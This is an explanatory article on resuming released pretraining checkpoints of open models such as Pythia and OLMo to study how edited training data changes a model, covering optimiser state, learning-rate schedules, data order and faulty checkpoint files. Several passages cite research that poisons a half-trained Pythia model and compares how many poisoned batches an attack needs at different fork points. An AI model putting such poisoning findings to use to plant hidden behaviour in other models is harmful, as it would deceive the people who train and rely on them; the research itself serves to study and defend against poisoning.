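# Resuming open checkpoints to study pretraining: how it works and when it matches training from scratch

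## What it means to resume a pretraining run

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. A computer adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network is good at guessing the next piece of a document from the pieces before it. Most developers who release a model release only the finished weights. A few also release copies saved during training, along with the training algorithm's internal memory and the exact order of the training text. A researcher can use these to return to the middle of the run, change the text that comes next, train for a few hundred steps and measure the difference. This costs a small fraction of what training a new model would, but it is much harder to establish whether it gives the same answer.

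### What happens in one step

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In each step of pretraining, the training program feeds in one batch of token sequences and compares the network's predictions with the tokens that came next. The loss measures the mismatch, and it is high when the network gave the real next token a low probability. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The learning rate scales the update and normally follows a schedule, rising during a short warm-up and then falling for most of the run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

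The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, subtracts the result from the weights and keeps no record of having done so. Language models usually train with an optimiser that does keep a record, most often Adam or its close variant AdamW. Kingma and Ba, in *Adam* (2014), define two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m(t) = β₁ · m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

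v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

The constants β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly old gradients lose influence. The change to a weight at step t is roughly the learning rate times m(t)/√v(t). A weight therefore moves much further when its gradients have pointed the same way for a while than when they keep changing sign. Both averages start at zero and are too small in the first steps, so Adam rescales them by a factor that depends on the step number.

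These averages are the optimiser state, and a run needs them as well as the weights to continue where it left off. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) calculate that with β₁ = 0.9, a batch's contribution to the first average shrinks to about half a percent of its original size after 50 steps. A batch therefore keeps affecting the weight updates for dozens of steps after it appears. A run restarted with empty averages loses these contributions, so its updates differ from the original run's even on identical data.

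### The training state and the map

Everything the next step depends on, apart from the next batch itself, makes up the training state:

S(t) = (θ(t), m(t), v(t), t, p(t), r(t))

Here θ stands for the weights, m and v for Adam's two averages, and t for the step number, which determines the learning rate and Adam's bias correction. p is the position in the data, and r is the state of the random-number generators, which matters if the program shuffles data as it goes or randomly switches off parts of the network. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) shortens this to a pair, the weights and everything the optimiser stores, and notes that one step changes both.

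Practical lists of what to save are longer. *CropCop* (2026), an image classifier for plant diseases, had to be trained within a cloud service's session limits, so its checkpoints included the weights, the optimiser, the learning-rate scheduler, the random-number generators, the offset within the data, the global step and a few other things. The concern was that an interrupted session could end up "silently becoming a different experiment", which can also happen when a language model's training is resumed.

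Training is then one operation repeated many times. Call it F, and let B(t+1) be the next batch:

S(t+1) = F(S(t), B(t+1))

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write training in the same form in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. If F is deterministic, one can rebuild the state at step t from an earlier saved state by rerunning only the steps in between. They use this to differentiate through an entire training run without storing every state.

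Resuming a run lets researchers do experiments on data even when the released checkpoints are quite far apart. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) wanted the step 2,150 version of a 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of fully open models. They had the checkpoint from step 2,000, so they loaded it with its optimiser state and trained it for 150 steps on the original batches.

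The next batch given to F can differ from the original one, though. If a researcher loads S(n), the state at some step n, and trains on edited versions of the next k batches, the result is the model that the original run would have produced with those edits. Step n is the *fork point*, the k steps after it are the *window*, and the edit is the *intervention*. The intervention's *dose* is how much of the training data it changes, measured in documents, in tokens or as a share of tokens. A *control rerun* starts from the same fork point and covers the same window with unedited data.

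### Two effects that are easy to confuse

Let φ be whatever the researcher measures on a model: accuracy on some questions, say, or a bias score. Write φ(a → b; data) for that measurement on a model that starts from the original run's state at step a and trains to step b on the given data. The *window effect* is

φ(n → n+k; changed) − φ(n → n+k; original)

With T for the last step of the full run, the *whole-run effect* is

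φ(0 → T; changed) − φ(0 → T; original)

A resumed run measures the effect on the first line. People usually want to know the second, the whole-run effect, which compares two finished models, one of them trained from scratch with the change in place throughout. The whole-run effect is the special case in which the fork point is step 0 and the window is the entire run. In practice the two effects can differ for several reasons. A model at step n has already learned a great deal from unedited text. The dose may be different, and so may the learning rate used on the edited text. And φ at the end of a short window is measured soon after the model trains on that text, whereas the effects of early data in a full run have had a long time to fade.

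The second term in the window effect comes from a control rerun, not from the developer's own checkpoint at step n+k, even where one exists. The resumed run may use different hardware or software versions from the original, and the restart itself may disturb the run. The control is subject to the same changes, so subtracting its result removes the effects the two runs share.

### Three questions

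Papers that use resumed runs often settle one of the following and leave the impression of having settled all three.

A control rerun should retrace the original run if the whole training state is restored and the arithmetic is deterministic. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) tests this by interrupting and restarting small models. A run of the language model GPT-2 matched the uninterrupted run exactly when the program preserved the full state. An image classifier scored slightly lower than its uninterrupted counterpart because the program rebuilt the data loader at each session, which changed the order of examples. Exact matches are difficult to get on larger jobs. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of OLMo training from the same state on the same ordered batches and got different results each time, which they attribute to the way training is distributed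 across many GPUs.

If the control run drifts from the original run, comparing it with the changed run is still valid, because both start from the same checkpoint and have the same disturbances. But the drift weakens the claim that the experiment shows how the original model would have turned out if its training had been changed.

**Is the effect larger than run-to-run noise?** Retracing the original run perfectly would not answer this, because any edit to a batch alters the gradient a little, even if the edit has nothing to do with what φ measures, and small differences can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every source of randomness from training, copied a network partway through, slightly perturbed one copy and trained both on identical batches. Very early in training, perturbing a single weight was enough to send the copies to separate solutions.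 This sensitivity fell quickely as training went on, so runs forked late should be less affected. In some cases, though, more pretraining made a language model less stable in later fine-tuning. The study measured differences in weights, losses and internal representations, so its results don't directly show how far a given test score would move.

The usual remedy is to repeat both the changed run and the control, then compare the difference in means with the spread across repeats. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition three to five times. On a machine that reproduced runs bit for bit, the repeats would show no spread, and the researcher would have to make some irrelevant change to the data to measure how much any change at all moves the score.

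**Does the window effect predict the whole-run effect?** A window effect can be large, clean and perfectly replicated and still be a poor guide to the full-run effect. The only direct check is to measure both, which few people can afford to do. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) came close in *The MultiBERTs*, before resumed runs of this kind were common. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an earlier Google model that learns by filling in masked words, and measured how strongly each copy tied occupations to genders. Their score is the correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the actual share of women and men in it, according to US labour statistics. To weaken the link between occupation and gender, they made a version of the training text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped.

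| Training | Average bias correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 million steps on ordinary text | 0.423 |
| The same models after 50,000 more steps on swapped text | 0.261 |
| New models, 2 million steps on swapped text | 0.192 |

The short stretch is 2.5% as long as the full run but produced about 70% of the reduction, which looks encouraging for short windows, at least for this kind of bias. When Sellam and colleagues counted uncertainty from both the random seeds and the 60 test occupations, they could not distinguish the remaining gap from chance (p = 0.13), but it was significant with the occupations held fixed (p = 0.005). Individual base models scored anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, so a single pair of models could have supported almost any conclusion.

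The experiment also differs slightly from the comparison defined above. It continued pretraining from finished models, without a control that trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text, and the new models had fewer masked words per sequence than the base models.

### What it saves

The arithmetic is easiest with Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model for 143,000 steps, on batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each:

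143,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 = 299,892,736,000 tokens

or about 300 billion. A window of 300 steps covers about 629 million tokens, which is 0.21% of the run.

Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took 33,500 GPU-hours on A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time. At the same speed, 300 steps take about 70 GPU-hours, or roughly nine hours on a machine with eight A100s. A serious experiment needs more than one run. Five runs with the change and five controls would take about 700 GPU-hours, excluding testing, or about 2% of one full training run. Measuring the effect of making the change throughout training would take at least another 33,500 GPU-hours for a single comparison, even with the released model as the control. Repeating both the changed run and the control five times would take about 335,000.

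Resuming from a checkpoint saves compute only if the resumed run is short, but a short run also limits how much experimental data the model can see. In 300 steps, a Pythia model trains on only 307,200 sequences.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers had continued training from saved models for years. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues publicly released a set of models with everything needed to resume the original run: 154 checkpoints per model, the optimiser states, and tools that rebuild the exact contents of every batch. To demonstrate this, they resumed several models near the end of training with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. They argued for this method partly on cost, but also because a resumed run on the same documents in the same order differs from the original only in the edit, whereas two models trained on different datasets differ in many ways at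 once. They considered training each model many times with different random seeds but rejected it as "ruinously expensive", since 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars.

Researchers who resume checkpoints often cite cost as the reason. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) observe that the expected findings from a project on one narrow aspect of model behaviour often don't justify training a general-purpose model from scratch, and they list experiments on intermediate checkpoints as one alternative. In one such experiment, Chang and colleagues restored OLMo's optimiser and schedule to track, step by step, how the model learned invented facts. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) could afford to pretrain dozens of models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, but they used a half-trained Pythia for their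 follow-up experiments because more full runs would have cost too much.

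## Which open models can be resumed

Resuming an open model's original training run partway, rather than just training the model further, requires more than most developers publish. In the notation above, you need the state S(n), the batches that came next, and F, the operation that turns one state into the next. In practice, F means the training code, a configuration file with settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and particular versions of the underlying software. EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo come closest to providing all of this, but both take some work to resume, and some Pythia files are badly mislabelled.

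### Data order and software

A public dataset alone doesn't determine which batches a model was trained on, because training programs cut and join documents into fixed-length sequences, and the result depends on the order in which they process the documents. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia twice, once on the Pile, its large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated version, with repeated documents removed. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so a 300-billion-token run goes through it about one and a half times. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences.

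EleutherAI therefore publishes the data already tokenised and shuffled. It recommends using these files instead of tokenising the Pile again, because they guarantee the original order (from a March 2025 copy of its instructions kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software). Downloading and joining the files takes more than a day.

Software versions can be harder to recover than the data. EleutherAI's release of the Pythia training code pointed to two build files, one for version 1.13 of the PyTorch library and one for 1.10. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated blog post, describes having to ask EleutherAI which was right. The correct version was 1.10, with matching old versions of several other packages.

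### What weights alone are good for

Many studies need only a series of saved weights. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 32 public checkpoints from each of four models to study the last matrix in a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They found that this matrix reorganises early in training. In Pythia, the main change happens between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through. But the saved weights could not show whether the matrix's learning rate controls the timing, so the researchers trained four small models from scratch to test this.

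Resuming a run requires both the optimiser state and the full-precision weights. The training program does most of its arithmetic in half precision, with about three significant digits, but keeps a full-precision copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost. Developers tend to publish only weights rounded to half precision, which are enough to use the model.

The full state is much larger. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model has exactly 6,857,302,016 weights, according to the size table in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card. A half-precision number takes two bytes. A full-precision weight and its two Adam averages take four bytes each, or twelve in total:

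6,857,302,016 × 2 bytes ≈ 13.7 GB

6,857,302,016 × 12 bytes ≈ 82.3 GB

The half-precision files in EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* repository total about 14 GB. A training checkpoint may also store this half-precision copy, which brings it to 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the half-precision weights alone. The ratio is about the same for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older EleutherAI model, whose download instructions list 39 GB without the optimiser state and 268 GB with it.

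At 14 bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would need about 15 terabytes. The main Pythia suite, which has eight model sizes each trained on two versions of the data, would need about 106 terabytes. According to its instructions in March 2025, EleutherAI still offered optimiser states only for the final step, because the files were large and it expected little demand. Researchers had to email for the rest. The final state is of little use here because a resumed run has to start from an earlier step, with some training left to repeat.

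### The releases that come closest

Pythia is now on Hugging Face in two forms. The main repositories hold weights in a convenient format, and separate repositories, with names beginning "neox-ckpt", hold the original files from GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training program. The best documented of these is EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, which has the weights, Adam's averages and the training configuration for all 154 checkpoints.

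Other sizes may be less complete. An unsigned 2026 note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports many optimiser files in the GPT-NeoX repositories, but with inconsistent naming and coverage. The sampled states also included the position in the learning-rate schedule and the random-number state. Some model weights have been missing too. In the Hugging Face discussion *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, users listed absent checkpoints for several models, and an EleutherAI contributor replied that the missing 12-billion-parameter ones had been uploaded.

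Pythia's checkpoints are at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which is too coarse for some questions. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 trained a new copy of one small model to study a brief period when it does worse than chance at choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The new run saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. A resumed run can also fill such gaps if the optimiser state is public.

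EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection adds nine runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and includes information on the data each seed used. The collection is useful for studying run-to-run noise, but the two smallest sizes need care. According to the unsigned note, the original 14- and 31-million-parameter models, which served as the tenth seed, trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the nine new runs used the standard one. In February 2026, EleutherAI moved the original models to names ending in "deduped" and put standard-Pile models under the old names. On its card for the 14-million-parameter model, EleutherAI confirms the deduplicated data but also writes that no standard version exists. Published comparisons between the original and the other seeds at these sizes therefore probably reflect a change of data as well as a change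 of seed.

The first OLMo models also have public intermediate checkpoints and a full record of the data order, according to *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024). The experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Nadkarni and colleagues show that researchers can get the optimiser state for at least some checkpoints, but rebuilding the data may take help. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues thank two people for help with this, one of them a lead developer of OLMo 2.

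OLMo 2 is the only one of these models whose developers released three versions of the final phase of pretraining, each on a different shuffle of the same 50 billion tokens. They did this for both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. Outsiders can compare the versions to get a rough idea of how much the order of late data matters, without doing any training. Bordt and Pawelczyk provide a software package for continuing the pretraining of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

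| Release | Sizes | Checkpoints | Check before resuming | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, main repositories | 70M to 12B | 154 per model | No optimiser state; faulty 2.8B files | EleutherAI |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX repositories | 1B; other sizes separately | 154 for 1B | Coverage at other sizes | EleutherAI |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 154 per seed | Optimiser state; data used for the original 14M and 31M models | *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* |
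| OLMo, first generation | 7B, among others | Many, including step 2,000 | Work needed to rebuild the batches | Nadkarni and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 1B and 7B, among others | At least 32 for 7B | Optimiser state at the chosen step | He and colleagues |

EleutherAI also lists two models from the LLM360 project, Amber and K2-65B, as similar efforts. Before resuming either of these or OLMo 3, a researcher first needs to check whether the optimiser state is public for the step where the experiment will begin. Even a release that is fully open in the usual sense, with weights, code and data, may not include it.

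### The Pythia 2.8B files

The worst known faults are in Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, a common choice for studying how models change during training. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* found five generations of the model on Hugging Face. The first two come from one training run of each version, and the later three appear to come from another.

| Generation | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
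|---|---|---|
| 1: pythia-2.7b | No noticeable fault | No noticeable fault |
| 2: pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3: neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4: neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduplicated model | Files intact |
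| 5: pythia-2.8b | Some formats have generation 4's fault; another copies the deduplicated model at each step | Files intact |

These faults could produce convincing false results. With some of the fifth-generation files, the standard model would appear fully trained at step 1,000 and show no improvement afterwards. With the others, the standard and deduplicated models would behave identically, and a researcher might conclude that removing duplicates from the training data makes no difference.

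Even where the files are intact, EleutherAI seems to have trained the "deduplicated" model on the standard Pile. In 2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter size because its checkpoints might not match the data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues later found much stronger evidence while looking for a way to prove that one model derives from another.

Their test works because a language model predicts text it trained on recently slightly better than text it trained on earlier. They sample sequences from the training data and score each one by the probability the model assigns to it. They then subtract an unrelated model's score, since some text is easier for any model to predict, and correlate the result with each sequence's position in training. If the model never trained on the data in that order, the expected correlation is zero. The measured correlations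 are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but the test can use up to a million sequences, and with that many, chance rarely produces a correlation above 0.003. The "deduplicated" 2.8-billion-parameter model matched the order of the standard Pile, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Another test in the blog post restarted the model from step 0 on each version of the Pile. In every setup that tried both versions, the run on the standard Pile ended slightly closer to the published weights. As expected, the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, which nobody suspected of being mislabelled, was closer to the run on the deduplicated Pile. The post describes the evidence as "convincing but not conclusive". Together with the correlation test, which doesn't depend on reproducing the training, it leaves little doubt that the suspected model was mislabelled.

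According to the post, EleutherAI is now fixing the corrupt files, but this will not change the data that the "deduplicated" model was trained on. Researchers can still resume training from this model, but they should use the standard Pile despite the repository's name.

### Testing a checkpoint first

Most of these faults take little time or compute to catch. Comparing the weights at two distant steps would have exposed the repeated checkpoints in minutes. For the correlation test on models derived from Pythia, Kuditipudi and colleagues settled on 100,000 tokens, less than 5% of what Pythia processes in one training step. The test was least reliable on the smallest models they tried, which had 1.4 billion parameters, so smaller models may need more text.

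The step number is worth checking separately because it determines the learning rate and the next batch. Three of the older "v0" Pythia models trained with batches twice as large as the rest, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the others by tokens seen, so the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is really from step 500. One way to test a label is to compare the model's loss on batches from just before and just after the labelled step. If the label is right, the loss should be slightly lower on the earlier batches, which the model has just seen.

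It also helps to record the exact version of every file, since the files under a given name can change, as they did for the 14- and 31-million-parameter models. According to EleutherAI's model cards, the default download is the same as the step 143,000 checkpoint. But for the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, the two downloads differed in one of their two weight formats, according to the unsigned note.

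None of this proves that the optimiser state is usable. To check, the researcher has to load everything, train for a few steps on the original batches and see whether the loss continues where it left off. For Pythia, the researcher can compare the loss with the curves EleutherAI has published from the original runs, which it describes as "messy".

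## Restoring the optimiser, learning rate and data position

Once the files have passed these checks, the researcher has to restore the training program to its state at the fork point, usually with far fewer GPUs than the developer had. Mistakes here rarely stop the program. Training continues and the loss looks plausible, but part of the measured window effect comes from the bad restart.

Souly and colleagues loaded the complete checkpoint of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model into GPT-NeoX. They kept every original setting except gradient accumulation, which they adjusted to suit their hardware, and the learning rate, which they changed in some experiments.

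### Finding the next batch

The original training program is the natural choice for resuming a run because the optimiser state is already in its format. EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-6.9b-v1* (2023) includes the training configuration as a file, so nobody has to retype the settings from the paper. Biderman and colleagues set dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to zero. A Pythia training step therefore involves no random choices once the data order is known, so restoring the random-number state hardly matters.

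The data position follows from the step number. Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, so by step 71,000 it has trained on 71,000 × 1,024 = 72,704,000 sequences, and the next batch starts with sequence 72,704,001. If the researcher has cut the batch to 32 sequences, a program that calculates the position from the current batch size skips only 71,000 × 32 = 2,272,000 sequences. It then resumes in the original run's 2,219th batch, on text the model was trained on much earlier.

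Gradient accumulation makes it possible to keep the original batch size on a small machine. Each copy of the model computes the gradient for as many sequences as fit in memory, then does the same for more sequences and adds the results. The optimiser updates the weights only after the whole batch has gone through:

batch size = copies of the model × sequences per copy × accumulation steps

Biderman and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. Each copy of the model was split across two GPUs, so there were 64 copies, each processing 16 sequences per training step. A machine with eight GPUs can hold four copies. If each copy can process eight sequences at a time, 32 accumulation steps give the original batch size of 1,024 sequences (4 × 8 × 32). The gradient is mathematically the same, but the program adds the numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs slightly.

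Accumulation saves memory but not compute, so some researchers use smaller batches instead. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught Pythia and OLMo 2 models an invented system of categories. They restored the optimiser state and the place in the data, but trained on batches of 32 sequences because their many runs would have needed too much compute at the full size. Their 10,000 steps cover 320,000 sequences, as much text as 312.5 original Pythia steps, but with 32 times as many weight updates. Their step counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of the original run.

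They repeated one experiment with the original batch size of 1,024 sequences. The main pattern held, but the models learned the categories more slowly. Each batch still contained the same number of inserted sequences, so the inserted text fell from 2–4% of the tokens to about 0.1%. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the larger batch on learning speed from that of the smaller share of inserted text.

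### The AdamW update with and without its history

AdamW turns its two running averages, m and v, into an update like this:

m̂(t) = m(t) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂(t) = v(t) / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η(t) · [ m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε) + λ · θ(t−1) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The first two lines correct the bias caused by starting the averages at zero. Thousands of steps into a run, both denominators are practically 1, so the correction has almost no effect.

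Now suppose that the researcher loads only the weights. The averages start again from zero and the step counter from 1. If the first batch gives a weight the gradient g, then

m(1) = (1 − β₁) · g, so m̂(1) = g

v(1) = (1 − β₂) · g², so v̂(1) = g²

Leaving out ε and weight decay, the weight changes by

−η · g / √(g²) = −η · sign(g)

Every weight moves by the full learning rate, however large or small its gradient, and the gradient determines only the direction.

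Most weights normally move much less than this. As a rough guide, suppose a weight's gradients are pure noise, equally likely to be positive or negative at every step. With β₁ = 0.9, averaging them shrinks the typical update to about 0.23 times the learning rate (√(0.1/1.9)). By that standard, the first update after a reset is more than four times too large. The typical update then falls to about 0.33 times the learning rate by the tenth step and 0.26 by the twentieth.

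Gradient clipping doesn't protect against this first step. Pythia's configuration scales down the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds 1, but this doesn't change the gradient's sign.

A partial restore can be worse than a clean reset. If the averages are empty but the step counter is still at 71,000, the program applies almost no bias correction. The first update is then (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate. With Pythia's β₂ of 0.95, the update is 0.45 times the learning rate, which is smaller than after a clean reset. With a β₂ of 0.999, the default that Kingma and Ba suggested for Adam, it is 3.2 times the learning rate.

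### How long the lost history matters

When the researcher does restore the averages, their old contents fade with each new batch. After k steps, the old value's weight in the average is βᵏ:

| Steps after the fork point | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 37% |

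Pythia uses decay rates of 0.9 for the average gradient and 0.95 for the average squared gradient (β₂), and Sobotka and colleagues list the same values for their OLMo 2 runs. At these rates, gradients from before the fork point have almost no weight in either average after 100 steps. In a model trained with β₂ = 0.999, they would still have most of the weight in the average squared gradient after 100 steps.

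Losing that 90% would not make the updates 90% wrong, because bias correction turns the new average into a proper average of the steps since the reset, and 100 recent squared gradients are often a fair substitute for a longer history. The substitute is worse for weights that matter mainly for rare words, because those words may not have appeared in the last 100 batches.

A reset can have a lasting effect even when the weight is down to 0.6%, because the oversized early updates have moved the model's parameters before the averages recover. Some training windows also end long before that recovery. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained on poisoned text for just ten steps, after which 60% of the second average still came from before the fork point.

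Rerunning the control with the same reset only partly solves the problem. An edited document in the first batch may produce a large gradient for a weight whose two averages are close to zero because recent text has barely used it. With the restored state, that weight moves by 0.45 times the learning rate, for the same reason as in the partial restore above. After a reset, it moves by the full learning rate. The reset therefore more than doubles the document's immediate effect on that weight, and subtracting the control can't correct this because the control never trains on the document.

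The restored averages also depend on the original batch size. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so a v built up from batches of 1,024 sequences is too small for batches of 32, and the first few dozen updates are somewhat too large. This is unlikely to matter much over 10,000 steps, as in the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues.

### Long runs where dropping the state made little difference

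Two groups have compared keeping the optimiser state with discarding it, both in continued pretraining, which aims to improve a finished model by training it on a large amount of new text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took a 405-million-parameter model trained on the Pile and continued training it on 40 billion tokens (about 17,700 steps) of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset. The runs with and without the old optimiser state followed slightly different paths at first but ended with similar losses, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to randomness.

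They point out that this is expected from the decay rates, since the old state contributes less than 0.0044% to the averages after 1,000 steps. That figure is roughly right for a decay rate of 0.99, but the contribution is far smaller for the rates they used, 0.9 and 0.95.

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, worked at a much larger scale. They took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more, or about 63,600 steps. They loaded the optimiser state, although they found a "negligible difference" in benchmark accuracy between loading it and starting it afresh. They give no figures for this comparison.

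These results are useful to anyone who wants to update a model and has only its weights, but they are weak evidence about a 100-step window, which is 0.6% as long as the shorter run and 0.2% as long as the longer one. Both groups based their conclusions on the end of their runs, long after the averages had refilled. The only difference Ibrahim and colleagues saw was at the beginning, which is all that a short resumed run covers. Validation loss and average accuracy are also broad measures, so a reset could leave both unchanged and still alter how well a model learns one invented fact.

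The low learning rates also made the tests less demanding. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate gradually from zero over about 1,300 steps. It was still below 4% of its peak after the first 50 steps, so even the oversized updates were small. Parmar and colleagues started from the lowest rate of the original schedule, a tenth of its peak, and decreased it from there. A run resumed in the middle of pretraining has neither protection, because it has to start at whatever rate the original run had reached.

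In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues started at the full peak rate with an empty optimiser state, and the validation loss briefly spiked. They attribute the spike to the combination of the high rate, noisy gradients from a new kind of text and the optimiser reset, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the reset alone. When the optimiser state is public, loading it avoids this uncertainty and requires a download and some disk space.

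### The learning rate at each fork point

The learning rate strongly affects how much a model learns from an edited batch, and in most open models it falls along a cosine curve. With a warm-up of w steps and T steps in total, the rate after warm-up is

η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · [1 + cos(π · (t − w)/(T − w))]

Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model has a peak rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, a minimum of a tenth of that, and 143,000 steps, the first 1% of which are warm-up. For the three fork points that Souly and colleagues compared, the formula gives:

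| Fork point | Learning rate | Relative to step 142,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 times |
| 71,000 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 times |
| 142,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

With the same gradients, an edited batch therefore moves the weights almost nine times as far at step 35,000 as at step 142,000. If the earlier model learns a planted fact better, this could be because a less mature model is more receptive to new facts or because its updates were larger. The two runs alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

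The formula may be slightly wrong for Pythia. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) used a cosine schedule with the same 10% minimum on a Pythia model, but the rate reached that minimum at 240 billion of 297 billion tokens and then stayed flat. A curve that decays towards zero but stops at 10% of the peak would behave this way. If Pythia's original scheduler did the same, the rate at step 71,000 was about 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, 9% lower than in the table, while the other two rates in the table hardly change. Reading the rate from the saved scheduler state is safer than recomputing it.

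The version of the model matters more. In the older "v0" release, the learning rates of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models fell to zero. At step 142,000, the v0 model's rate was at least a hundred times lower than the rate in the table. An experiment resumed from that step at the v0 rate would find almost no effect from any edit, and a researcher might conclude that late training data don't matter.

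Within a short window, by contrast, holding the learning rate constant does no harm. Over the 300 steps after step 71,000, for example, the scheduled rate falls by only about 0.5%. But if the scheduler restarted at step 1 with Pythia's own warm-up of 1,430 steps, the rate would reach only 7% of its peak by the end of a 100-step window. The model would learn very little, so the run would look stable.

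### Original, fixed or raised

For a single fork point, the original learning rate is the obvious choice, because the original run would have trained on the edited batches at that rate. The original rates can also suit a comparison of fork points if the aim is to find when a developer's model is most sensitive to bad data, because the developer's learning rate affects that sensitivity. But since the rate can differ between fork points, this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the model's maturity.

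Giving every fork the same learning rate is an attempt to isolate the effect of the model's maturity. Souly and colleagues used the rate from step 142,000 for all three fork points, so the step 35,000 model trained at about 11% of its own rate. Such a sudden drop resembles the decay at the end of many training runs, which usually lowers the loss regardless of the data. Souly and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the original rates, which avoids the drop but lets the learning rate vary along with maturity. The number of poisoned batches needed for a successful attack was roughly the same. Because the two versions have different flaws, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

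In most of their experiments, Sobotka and colleagues held the learning rate constant at the value saved with the checkpoint. When they compared fork points, they instead used the same rate for every run of a given model, so that the checkpoints' positions on the original schedule wouldn't drive the result. That rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

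The small Pythia model's own learning rate peaks at 6 × 10⁻⁴ and ends at 6 × 10⁻⁵. The common rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is half of what the model used just after warm-up and five times what it used at the end. Somewhere past step 70,000, the common rate becomes higher than the model's own, and the gap grows at each later fork point. In the run from step 0, the problem is instead that the first update moves every weight by the full 3 × 10⁻⁴, because the optimiser's averages are empty and there is no warm-up.

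In these experiments, models generally learned the categories better at later fork points. All forks used the same learning rate, so larger steps in later models can't explain this. But that rate was higher relative to the model's original rate at later forks, so the jump in rate, as well as the model's maturity, could have contributed to the trend. Running the same forks at their original learning rates would help to settle this. If later models still learned the categories better despite much smaller updates, a raised learning rate could not be the reason.

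They list a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Pythia in general, but in the published schedule the 160-million-parameter model's rate is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at step 50,000, their default fork point. If they loaded that rate from the checkpoint, as they describe, their main runs used a rate about 50% higher than the one in their comparison of fork points.

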